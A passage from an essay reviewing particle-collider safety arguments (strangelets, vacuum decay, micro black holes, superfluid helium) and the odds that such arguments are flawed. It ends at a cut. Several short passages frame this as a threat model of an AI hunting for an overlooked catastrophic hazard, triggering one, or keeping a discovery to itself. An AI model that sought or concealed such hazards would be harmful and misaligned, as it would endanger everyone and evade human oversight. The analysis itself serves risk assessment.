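Physicists still don't know whether the vacuum could decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 105 specialists and received 20 replies. Seven put the chance that our vacuum is not in its lowest energy state at 70 to 95 per cent, because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, predicts this. Seven others put it at 10 per cent or less, mostly because they doubted that the Standard Model holds at such extreme energies. The other six answered 50 per cent, and many of them meant only that nobody can tell. *Higgs Criticality and the Metastability Bound* (Detering, Enguita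 and colleagues, 2025) adds that undiscovered physics at TeV energies or lower might also destabilise the vacuum. The case for safety therefore depends more on the number of natural collisions than on a theory of the vacuum.

### How a strangelet might grow

A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei, just as nuclei repel each other. It would collect electrons and remain in concrete or steel as an unusual kind of atom. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it, which would make the strangelet positive. If its stable state were negative, it would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of "no absolute barrier" to this growth if such an object existed.

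In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) wrote that a growing strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually convert the whole planet into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres, possibly in an explosion like a supernova. They suspected that the public alarm began when Frank Wilczek compared strangelets to the fictional ice-nine in *Scientific American*, in reply to a letter from Walter Wagner, a critic of the collider. Wilczek later served as one of the four Brookhaven reviewers.

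For a disaster at RHIC, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star. Very small lumps would have to survive long enough to come to rest, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make one. The Brookhaven reviewers thought each of these unlikely:

- Searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere.
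- Surface effects should make small lumps less stable than large ones.
- Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would leave it positively charged.
- A collision at RHIC heats matter to more than a trillion degrees, while a strangelet is cold and loosely bound. Making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

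They also put a number on the last point. In earlier experiments, each proton or neutron added to a clump of particles made the clump about 50 times rarer. The reviewers estimated that each strange quark would make it about 5 times rarer again. A negative strangelet with the mass of 20 protons would need about 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two particles, so 18 more would have to join it, and the chance per collision is about

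0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^-46

Over RHIC's lifetime that comes to about 2 × 10^-35. The estimate errs on the high side by assuming that a clump of the right ingredients always turns into a strangelet, but it also assumes that physicists know all the ways a strangelet could form. Both groups accepted that the theory of quark forces could not settle whether strange matter is stable, and looked for evidence that didn't depend on that theory.

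### Counting collisions on the Moon

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly. On Earth they mostly hit light nuclei in the air, and those collisions are less likely to make strange matter than collisions between iron nuclei. About 5 × 10^12 iron nuclei hit the Moon every second with an energy of at least 10 GeV (billion electronvolts) per proton or neutron, roughly the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator. About 1.2 per cent of the nuclei in lunar soil are iron, which gives 6 × 10^10 iron-iron collisions per second. Jaffe and colleagues took the Moon's age as 5 billion years, or about 1.5 × 10^17 seconds, which gives a total of about 10^28 iron-iron collisions.

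In these collisions, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so most of the debris flies onward at high speed. At RHIC, two nuclei with equal energy meet head-on and their momentum cancels, so whatever they produce may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped, whereas a slow one could settle in the walls of the machine and start to grow. According to the reviewers' formula, a strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a single negative charge would have about a 1 in 6 chance of stopping intact in lunar soil if it were moving at a tenth of the speed of light, and about a 1 in 1,400 chance at a fifth of the speed of light.

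The reviewers dealt with this by modelling how fast strangelets would emerge. In other kinds of collision a few of the products move slowly relative to the nucleus that was hit, and they assumed that the same would be true of strangelets. They tried several versions of the model. In the least favourable, a strangelet made on the Moon was about 300,000 times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC, and they rounded this up to a million. The Moon's 10^28 collisions then count as only 10^22, and the chance of a disaster at RHIC is at most about

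2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^22 = 2 × 10^-11

or 1 in 50 billion over ten years. The limit depends heavily on which natural collisions are similar enough to RHIC's to count:

| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon so far | After allowing for break-up | Limit on the chance of a disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10^28 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Gold hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10^23 | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-6 |
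| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^-5 |
| Gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^11 | No useful limit |

Jaffe and colleagues gave the most weight to the strongest limit. They considered iron a reasonable substitute for gold, and they expected strangelets to form more easily at energies below RHIC's. Playing devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) pointed out that the Moon gives no limit at any strangelet speed if only collisions between two nuclei as heavy as gold can make dangerous strangelets.

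### Head-on collisions in space

Dar and colleagues made the worst possible assumption about speed, that strangelets form only at rest in the middle of a collision. None of those made on the Moon would then survive, so the team turned to a natural equivalent of a collider, the rare head-on collisions in space between two cosmic rays with nearly the same energy. A strangelet made this way would be slow. It would drift with the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star, and would then consume the star.

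Let p be the chance that one collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Counting only collisions between nuclei about as heavy as gold or lead, at RHIC's energy or above, they calculated that 10 billion years of head-on collisions would leave 10^-41 × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. The gas that forms a star like the Sun fills about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so an average star would contain 10^16 × p of them. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars. Spread over 10 billion years, that means 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars destroyed per year. Astronomers see no more than about 5 supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and could hardly have overlooked a new kind of explosion half as common as that. So

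2.5 × 10^16 × p < 0.0025, which gives p < 10^-19

RHIC would make about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, and the annual risk would be below 2 × 10^-9. Dar and his co-authors concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If strangelets consume stars too slowly to cause an explosion, the extra light from those stars would still put a limit on the risk. In the most pessimistic case, that limit would allow five million years of safe running.

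This argument has a different weakness. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. In that case, one made at RHIC would have time to stop and begin growing, while one made in space would decay harmlessly. Jaffe and colleagues thanked Kent and the letter-writer, Wagner, for correspondence on this point. Kent added that a strangelet might react harmlessly with hydrogen, the main ingredient of interstellar gas, but dangerously with the heavier nuclei found on Earth.

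The Brookhaven reviewers conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on strangelets. They replied that a loophole in a limit does not make the disaster any more likely, and regarded their theoretical arguments as sufficient. Having two limits also helps their case. The limit from space does not apply to short-lived strangelets, but the limit from the Moon does, since they would have as much time to grow in lunar rock as at RHIC. If strangelets form only at rest, the Moon limit fails but the space limit still holds. To evade both, strangelets would need two unrelated properties, in addition to meeting the four conditions that theorists already doubted.

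Kent also briefly considered deliberate misuse, which this literature rarely discusses. Inside the Sun, pressure overwhelms electrical repulsion, so even a positively charged strangelet might start a runaway reaction there. A malicious group that obtained contaminated laboratory material could threaten to send it to the Sun. Kent presumed that any group able to send a spacecraft there could make credible threats of catastrophe anyway. Pimpale similarly argues that an AI would not need an unknown effect to cause a catastrophe.

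### What RHIC's data added

The LHC also collides heavy nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and cosmic rays become much rarer as energy rises. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC, reducing it from 500 million years to a little under 10,000. They suggested either finding better limits from stars or relying more on the physics of the collisions.

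Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, used several years of measurements from RHIC. They found that the mix of particles from a gold-gold collision, even rare particles containing three strange quarks, closely matched what a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees would emit. Nearly all strangelets would melt in such heat. RHIC's data also confirmed that the surplus of matter over antimatter becomes more thinly spread as collision energy rises, and a strangelet needs a dense supply of that surplus. Both results suggest that the LHC is less likely to make strangelets than RHIC was, and that RHIC was less likely to do so than earlier machines.

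The measurements also counted against distillation, the only proposed mechanism that might have worked better at high energy. In distillation, a hot cloud of quarks cools slowly and sheds strange antiquarks, so strange quarks build up in what remains. But the cloud at RHIC expanded at about half the speed of light and fell apart within 10^-23 seconds.

Two more results supported the limit from the Moon. RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described the particles they produced. The particles' speeds also varied at least as much as the Brookhaven reviewers had assumed for strangelets. These results weaken Kent's objection about gold but don't remove it, because the measurements come from ordinary particles and nobody has ever seen a strangelet to check whether it behaves the same way.

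For proton collisions, Ellis and colleagues could compare the number expected at the LHC with the number cosmic rays have already caused. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary target needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match an LHC collision, because most of its energy carries the debris forward. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least that energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two largest detectors were each expected to record about 10^17 collisions, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes. The figure is about a billion for the Sun and 10^31 for all the stars in the visible universe.

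The difference in speed still matters for some of the hypothetical products. It doesn't matter for a vacuum bubble, which would expand however fast it was moving. Magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might break up protons, would carry such a strong magnetic charge that the Earth would stop even fast ones. Neutral black holes are the difficult case, because a fast one might pass straight through the Earth.

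Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, which had commissioned the review. But the measurements they relied on came from another laboratory, and the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions could test the furnace model.

### Larger colliders

Physicists are now discussing much more powerful colliders. *Input to the SCAC Facilities Subcommittee from the U.S. Muon Collider Collaboration*, a 2026 submission, compares a 100 TeV proton collider with a 10 TeV collider for muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons.

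The cosmic-ray argument still applies to the proton machine. A cosmic ray would need about 5 × 10^18 electronvolts to match the machine's collisions, and detectors have recorded some with around 10^20. Cosmic rays with the required energy are so rare that the Earth's record would give a much smaller margin than it does for the LHC, and a reviewer would have to rely more on the Sun and other stars.

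Muon collisions are harder to compare with nature. A muon at rest decays in about two millionths of a second, so two fast ones seldom meet in space. The collaboration stresses that muon and proton collisions are substantially different. A reviewer could reasonably argue that natural proton collisions reach far higher energies and produce many of the same particles, but this argument adds a theoretical step that isn't necessary for a proton collider.

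### Why survival alone proves little

Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) observed that people can only find themselves in a place that has survived. Suppose vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape by luck, and anyone who asked about the risk would live in one of them. They would see a long safe history and might wrongly conclude that the danger was small, a bias known as an observer selection effect.

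We can avoid the bias by looking at bodies whose destruction we would have survived. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. A converted planet would keep its mass, so astronomers would still detect its pull on the orbits of the others. Many stars have lasted over 10 billion years. The supernova limit of Dar and colleagues also avoids the bias because it comes from distant stars. Correcting for the bias therefore matters little for strangelets, unless the destruction of one body would have led to our own.

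Vacuum decay is different, because its bubble travels almost as fast as the light that would warn us of it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth instead. If decay were common, most regions of space would not last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. With an average of one disaster per billion years at any given place, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last until 5 billion years after the Big Bang as until 9.1 billion years, when the Earth formed. They multiplied an estimate of when habitable planets form by this survival probability:

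share of observers whose planet formed at time t ∝ (rate of planet formation at t) × e^(-t/τ)

Here τ is the average time between disasters. If τ were short, observers would be very unlikely to find themselves on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They then assumed, based on the Brookhaven review, that nature triggers such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, and calculated that the risk from accelerators is less than 10^-12 per year.

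Within weeks, Kent (2005) replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, concluding that the method fails for most of the disasters on the original list. If a disaster can only strike a planet that already exists, a planet that formed late has had no more time to be hit than an early one had at the same age, so the Earth's formation date can't be used to estimate the risk. The method can work for vacuum decay, which would also stop any planet from forming later in the same region. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and based the other limits on the ages of planets and stars.

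He also objected to the factor of a thousand. On cautious assumptions, he said, the Brookhaven analysis supports a factor of only ten, which would make the limit 10^-10 per year. (He did not think that even 10^-12 was obviously small enough.)

Neither paper makes the comparison, but correcting the error that Tegmark and Bostrom found barely changes the conclusion about vacuum decay, because there have been so many natural collisions. A disaster every 1.1 billion years would mean about 12 over the age of the universe, while the original argument allowed about one. Dividing 12 by the 10^47 natural collisions and multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions gives a limit of about 2.4 × 10^-35 on the probability of a disaster at RHIC, instead of 2 × 10^-36.

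### Conditions that nature does not produce

Cosmic rays are good evidence about the safety of violent collisions because they produce more violent ones than our colliders do. They provide little evidence about matter that someone has cooled, purified or carefully arranged. Nielsen made a similar point about ice-nine. This suggests that an AI searching for a hidden hazard would have little reason to look among particle collisions.

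The physicists surveyed by Stone and colleagues disagreed over how far nature's experiments reach. They had to suppose that the vacuum can decay, and say how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger it. Eleven of the 20 answered 0 per cent. Four of them reasoned that nature would already have done it, either in the extreme heat of the early universe or at some time since. Five answered 90 per cent or more, because a civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything that physics allows. (The reported average of 18.8 per cent is hard to square with these answers, since five replies of 90 per cent would by themselves bring the average to 22.5.)

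Even the second group was thinking of devices such as a particle accelerator as wide as the Sun. An AI with a modest lead could not build one, so vacuum decay does not meet the condition that somebody could trigger the effect with attainable energy and materials. Stone and his co-authors say that the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders. They also suspect that some respondents gave low answers, perhaps unconsciously, to avoid alarming the public.

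Reviewers couldn't use cosmic rays to assess one worry about the LHC, which concerned its cooling system. The magnets sit in liquid helium at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, colder than the background temperature of space. At that temperature helium is a superfluid, a type of Bose-Einstein condensate, in which many atoms behave as a single object. In 2001, physicists used a magnetic field to make the atoms in a different condensate, of rubidium, attract each other instead of repelling. The condensate collapsed and threw out a burst of atoms, which they called a "Bose-nova". Some people feared that the LHC's helium might do the same on a much larger scale, or that the bursts were a form of nuclear fusion.

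Fairbairn and McElrath (2008), in *There is no explosion risk associated with superfluid Helium in the LHC*, answered with atomic physics. Using a magnetic field to make atoms attract each other depends on small differences between energy levels that come from an atom's unpaired electrons and the spin of its nucleus. Helium-4 has no unpaired electrons and its nucleus has no spin, so the method can't work on it. Fusing two helium nuclei doesn't release energy, and fusing three, which does, requires conditions like those in the dense cores of old stars. If some unknown effect did make the helium collapse, the helium would warm up and stop being a superfluid, and engineers had designed the cooling system to carry heat away.

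They also pointed out that physicists first liquefied helium in 1908 and have used it all over the world since, including as a target for particle beams, without a single spontaneous explosion. This is useful evidence, but a century of laboratory work is a far shorter record than billions of years of cosmic rays. The argument depends mainly on a correct understanding of helium, which physicists know much better than strange matter.

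On 19 September 2008, the same month their paper is dated, an electrical fault during tests of the LHC's magnets caused an arc that badly damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The accident involved no exotic physics, but Sakharov (2026) reports in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the helium escaped much faster than in the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

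## How often a safety argument turns out to be wrong

In 2007, before the helium accident, one of the LHC's magnet units blew apart during a test because of a design error. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, who was "dumbfounded" that his staff had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews had also missed it.

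Expert reviewers make mistakes, but a mistake in a safety argument doesn't always mean the danger is real. The dispute over whether the LHC could make a black hole is a good test of this, because physicists had to rebuild their case for safety twice in nine years.

### How collider black holes became possible

Any mass becomes a black hole if it is squeezed inside its Schwarzschild radius, which is proportional to the mass and to the strength of gravity. With gravity at its familiar strength, all the energy of an LHC collision would have to fit within about 4 × 10^-50 metres to form a black hole. A collision can concentrate energy only to about 10^-20 metres, which is more than 10^29 times too large. According to Johnson, physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.

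But nobody had measured gravity at such short distances. Some theorists had proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and that gravity spreads into them while the other forces do not. At distances smaller than the extra dimensions, the force would then be

force ∝ (mass 1 × mass 2) ÷ r^(D − 2)

Here r is the distance between the masses and D is the total number of dimensions, including time. Halving the distance makes gravity 4 times stronger in the usual four dimensions and 16 times stronger with two extra dimensions. The Planck mass, the energy at which gravity becomes a strong force, could then be a few TeV instead of about 2 × 10^15 TeV.

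In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC could make black holes if the Planck mass was low enough. *Collider Searches for Extra Spatial Dimensions and Black Holes* (2008) gives a rate of about one per second in favourable cases.

CERN responded with a new safety review in 2003, which relied on Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes emit particles and so lose mass. Small ones are hotter and evaporate faster. One made at the LHC should last only about 10^-26 seconds, which is too short to swallow anything.

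Nobody has ever observed Hawking radiation. Before the 2003 review, *Production and Detection of Black Holes at Neutrino Array* mentioned in a note at the end that the physicist Benjamin Harms and his colleagues had concluded that black holes "would likely not evaporate" if there were extra dimensions. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, co-wrote a paper suggesting that the radiation might depend on unknown physics at very short distances. CERN therefore needed a safety argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong about the radiation.

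### Stars as a test of stable black holes

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one fails.

They first defended evaporation on more general grounds. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays unless a conservation law forbids it. A black hole made from ordinary quarks has no conserved property that lighter particles couldn't carry away, so it should decay almost at once. They also quoted a later talk by Unruh, who thought Hawking's derivation was shaky but the effect "almost certainly right".

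The second argument concerned electric charge. Quarks are charged, so most black holes made from them would be too, and a charged object loses energy as it moves through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. If stable charged black holes could exist, cosmic rays would have been depositing them in the Sun for billions of years. A black hole could avoid being stopped this way if it lost its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles in empty space. But that process rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate.

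The third argument assumed that such black holes exist anyway. A neutral one made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival is no reassurance. Most of those made at the LHC would also escape, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A trapped black hole would grow at a rate of

mass gained per second = π × (capture radius)² × density × speed

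The capture radius is the distance from which the black hole can pull matter in, and the speed is the black hole's speed relative to that matter. At first the black hole would have to tear single nuclei away from the electric forces that hold them in place. Later, whole atoms would flow in. But extra dimensions strengthen gravity only at distances smaller than the dimensions. Once the capture radius exceeded that size, the black hole would have only ordinary gravity, which is weak for such a light object. The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller each one must be, and the sooner growth slows.

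| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 4 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

The Sun will last about another five billion years, so the worrying case is two extra dimensions. A single extra dimension can be just as dangerous, but it is possible only if space is sharply curved along it.

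White dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth, provide the test. A particle crossing one meets about two million times as much matter as it would crossing the Earth, which is enough to stop a neutral black hole in all the dangerous cases. Giddings and Mangano chose white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. They also considered the pessimistic case in which all the cosmic rays are iron nuclei. An iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each collides with less energy. Even then, a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

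A black hole would take roughly 19,000 times as long to consume the Earth as to consume a white dwarf. A white dwarf that has lasted 100 million years therefore suggests that the Earth is safe for nearly two trillion years. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable stars, most of them about 100 million years old or much older. One, WD2159-754, is about 2.5 billion years old.

With four or more extra dimensions, the heaviest black holes might pass through a white dwarf, so the two physicists turned to neutron stars, which are far denser. A neutron star's magnetic field keeps out most energetic cosmic rays, but many neutron stars have a companion star. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would make neutral black holes, and some of these would reach the neutron star because magnetic fields don't deflect them. This evidence is less secure, because it depends on how many cosmic rays are single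 protons. It also matters less, because with that many extra dimensions a black hole would take longer to destroy the Earth than the Sun has left to live.

### Plaga's challenge

In August 2008, a month before the LHC started up, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (Plaga, 2008) described a black hole that could harm the Earth but would not consume a white dwarf.

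Plaga used a model by Harms and Roberto Casadio in which very small black holes emit Hawking radiation much more weakly than Hawking calculated, but radiate more as they grow. In his example, a slow black hole grows to about a kilogram in under three milliseconds. It then stops growing because its radiation pushes matter away as strongly as gravity pulls it in, a balance called the Eddington limit. At that point it gives off about 5 × 10^16 watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second and about a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun.

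The black hole would add only about one ten-thousandth of the heat that a white dwarf already loses as it cools, and it would need far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. Astronomers could therefore see plenty of old white dwarfs even if each contained such a black hole.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied to Plaga later that month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. The usual formula for Hawking radiation depends on a black hole's radius. For the radius in Plaga's example, 10^-7 metres, it gives about a tenth of a microwatt, 10^23 times less than the supposedly weak radiation he claimed. They said that he had used the relation between mass and radius for ordinary four-dimensional space, where a black hole of that mass would be far smaller and hotter.

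Plaga replied in a revised version that he had deliberately used a different formula, from Casadio and Harms. He had, but the problem remains. Their formula needs a transition mass, at which a black hole begins to radiate normally. Plaga set this mass at 190,000 kilograms and used the four-dimensional formula to calculate the power there. In four dimensions, a black hole of that mass would have a radius of about 3 × 10^-22 metres, not 10^-7.

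Plaga acknowledged that nobody knew the transition mass. For the extra dimension in his example, his limits put it between about half a kilogram and 4 × 10^20 kilograms. If it is near the lower limit, black holes evaporate before they can grow. If it is near the upper limit, they barely radiate and would consume white dwarfs, so the survival of those stars is evidence against this case. The danger exists only in between, although Plaga considered that range wide. Casadio and his colleagues themselves argued against catastrophic growth in 2009, but they assumed a transition mass below 10,000 kilograms. Plaga calculated that the danger would begin at about 13,000 kilograms and saw no good reason to exclude transition masses that high.

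Plaga also objected that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes of at least three times the Planck mass, though a collider might make lighter ones too. They had left those out because theory is unreliable for them, and they did not answer his objection. If the lighter black holes interacted with matter more weakly than expected, they might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. With two extra dimensions, a reduction of less than tenfold in the strength of interaction could be enough. Neutron stars would stop some of these black holes because they have thousands of times more stopping power, but the evidence from them is less secure.

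### What physicists overturned

In 2001, theorists overturned the 1999 safety argument, but its conclusion may still be true. The argument assumed that gravity behaves the same way at tiny distances as at large ones. Nobody has shown that this assumption is false, only that physicists weren't justified in taking it for granted. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) noted in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* that the LHC had so far found no hint of new physics.

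The 2003 safety case made a different kind of mistake by relying entirely on Hawking radiation, an effect nobody had observed. Nearly all physicists still expect black holes to evaporate this way, as Ellis and colleagues did in their 2008 review.

The physicists kept concluding that the LHC is safe even as their reasons changed, which Johnson finds suspicious. He also quotes Ellis, who told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation. Mangano belonged to the review group and co-wrote the paper on which its black hole findings rested, so the review was hardly an independent check on that paper. Johnson is right that this is a poor way to settle a question with such high stakes, but the later arguments were better than the earlier ones. The physicists moved from relying on a theory of gravity that nobody had tested at short range,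 to a predicted effect that nobody had observed, and then to stars that astronomers can observe with large telescopes.

Sokolov and Pshirkov later found a small error in the 2008 calculation. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that all black holes made at the LHC would have the lowest possible mass, so their estimate of the number trapped in the Earth was too low. In the newer calculation, for a 100 TeV collider, the same assumption would have missed between about a third and a half of the trapped black holes. Such an error could understate the danger, but it made little difference here because the case for safety didn't depend on the number trapped.

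The two authors also found that the white dwarf argument is weaker for the larger machine. With two extra dimensions, it excludes neutral black holes only if the Planck mass is below 7.3 TeV, which leaves what they call "some loophole". Their formulas imply that a black hole not excluded by this argument would still need more than two million years to consume the Earth.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

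Ord and colleagues used the collider reviews to make a general point about very small probabilities. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really calculated the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the calculated risk is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

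P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 10^-6

The true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A second, independent argument would therefore help much more than a more precise calculation, which would hardly help at all.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and his co-authors began with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate rises to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal receives as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

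Simple slips are even more common. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. Dar and colleagues derived their strangelet limit in around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the annual risk they calculated.

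These rates are only a rough guide to collider reviews, because medicine differs from particle physics and far more people have checked the LHC argument than check an ordinary paper. More importantly, only an error large enough to change the conclusion makes an argument unsound, and an error of a factor of two would matter very little to a limit with a millionfold margin.

Ord and colleagues also divide errors into three types:

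- In a theory error, the background science is wrong or incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, was unknown at the time.
- In a model error, the science is adequate but somebody applies it badly, as the designers of Castle Bravo did when they ignored one of the lithium isotopes.
- In a calculation error, somebody gets the sums or units wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

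An argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If those chances were, for illustration, 99.9, 99 and 99.5 per cent, the argument would have a 1.6 per cent chance of being flawed.

The collider debate has examples of problems with theory, models and calculations. The claim that black holes were impossible depended on an untested theory of gravity. The estimated number of trapped black holes was too low because the model gave them all the same mass. Kent found that versions of both RHIC papers misstated some of their risk figures, possibly because of typing errors. Repeating a calculation is a good way to catch arithmetic mistakes, but it can't reveal a gap in a theory that everyone shares.

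### Whether a flaw means danger

The main objection to this reasoning is that a bad argument for safety seldom means that something is dangerous, because people often give bad reasons for things that are true. The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar point about their strangelet limits, and Kent accepted that the loopholes he had found did not weaken the theoretical case for safety.

The objection shows how much the result depends on P(X|not A), but it doesn't refute the formula. The table varies P(X|not A) and keeps the other two numbers from the illustration.

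| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

With the last figure, the possibility of a flaw makes almost no difference.

Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They calculate how small it would have to be for the LHC to be worth running. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the total risk must be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

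The black hole debate offers one way to construct that argument. Suppose the white dwarf evidence is worthless. A disaster of the kind Giddings and Mangano studied would still require four conditions: the Planck mass is within the LHC's reach, black holes don't evaporate, they lose their charge anyway, and gravity remains unusually strong out to about 20 nanometres. If, for illustration, we give the failure of evaporation a chance of 1 in 1,000 and each of the others 1 in 10, the chance of all four is one in a million, far below 0.15 per cent. Giddings and Mangano would probably choose a smaller number, since they say that most physicists consider the failure of evaporation "exceedingly improbable, if not impossible".

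This estimate is weak because it covers only one route to disaster. Plaga's black holes evaporate, though slowly, so they do not meet all four conditions. A physicist who had used those conditions to estimate P(X|not A) in early 2008 would have left out Plaga's scenario. P(X|not A) has to include routes that nobody has described, and we have little evidence about those except the historical record.

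Critics have found at least five faults in the collider safety arguments: the claim that black holes were impossible, the reliance on evaporation alone, the loopholes in the strangelet limits, the failure to account for the observer selection effect, and the simplified count of trapped black holes. None has so far turned out to hide a real danger, but five is a small sample. If one flaw in ten hid a danger, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that all five were harmless. The sample is also biased towards harmless flaws, because nobody would survive to record a catastrophic one. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, a flawed prediction did hide a deadly effect, and the people who made the prediction survived to report it. However, a bomb, unlike a collider, is designed to release energy.

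### What a better reasoner could find

A more capable scientist, human or AI, would probably find flaws in safety arguments that reviewers have accepted, but finding a hazard is much harder. Using the illustration's 1 in 1,000 figures, the scientist would have to examine about a thousand arguments to find one with a flaw, and about a million to find one where the catastrophe is real. Physicists have written only a handful of formal safety reviews.

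If such an AI had existed in 1999, it might have noticed that extra dimensions could allow collider black holes and that nobody had observed black holes evaporating. It could also have thought of the white dwarfs. It would then have reached the 2008 conclusion nine years early, without gaining a weapon. Physicists noticed the possibility of collider black holes within about two years and discussed it openly, so an AI with a modest lead would have had little time to keep the idea to itself.

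An AI would have a better chance of finding a missed hazard where reviewers had relied on one untested theory and had no observations to support their conclusion if the theory was wrong. Its chances might be better still where nobody had carried out a review. Most experiments have never had a formal safety argument, and an AI could search those too.

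## Dangerous effects that were discovered late

Formal safety reviews are rare, so much of the evidence about what scientists miss comes from effects that surprised them during a test or after years of ordinary use. The useful facts about each case are how long the effect went unnoticed, whether a calculation or a measurement revealed it, and whether a better scientist could have found it sooner with the data available then.

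### Castle Bravo

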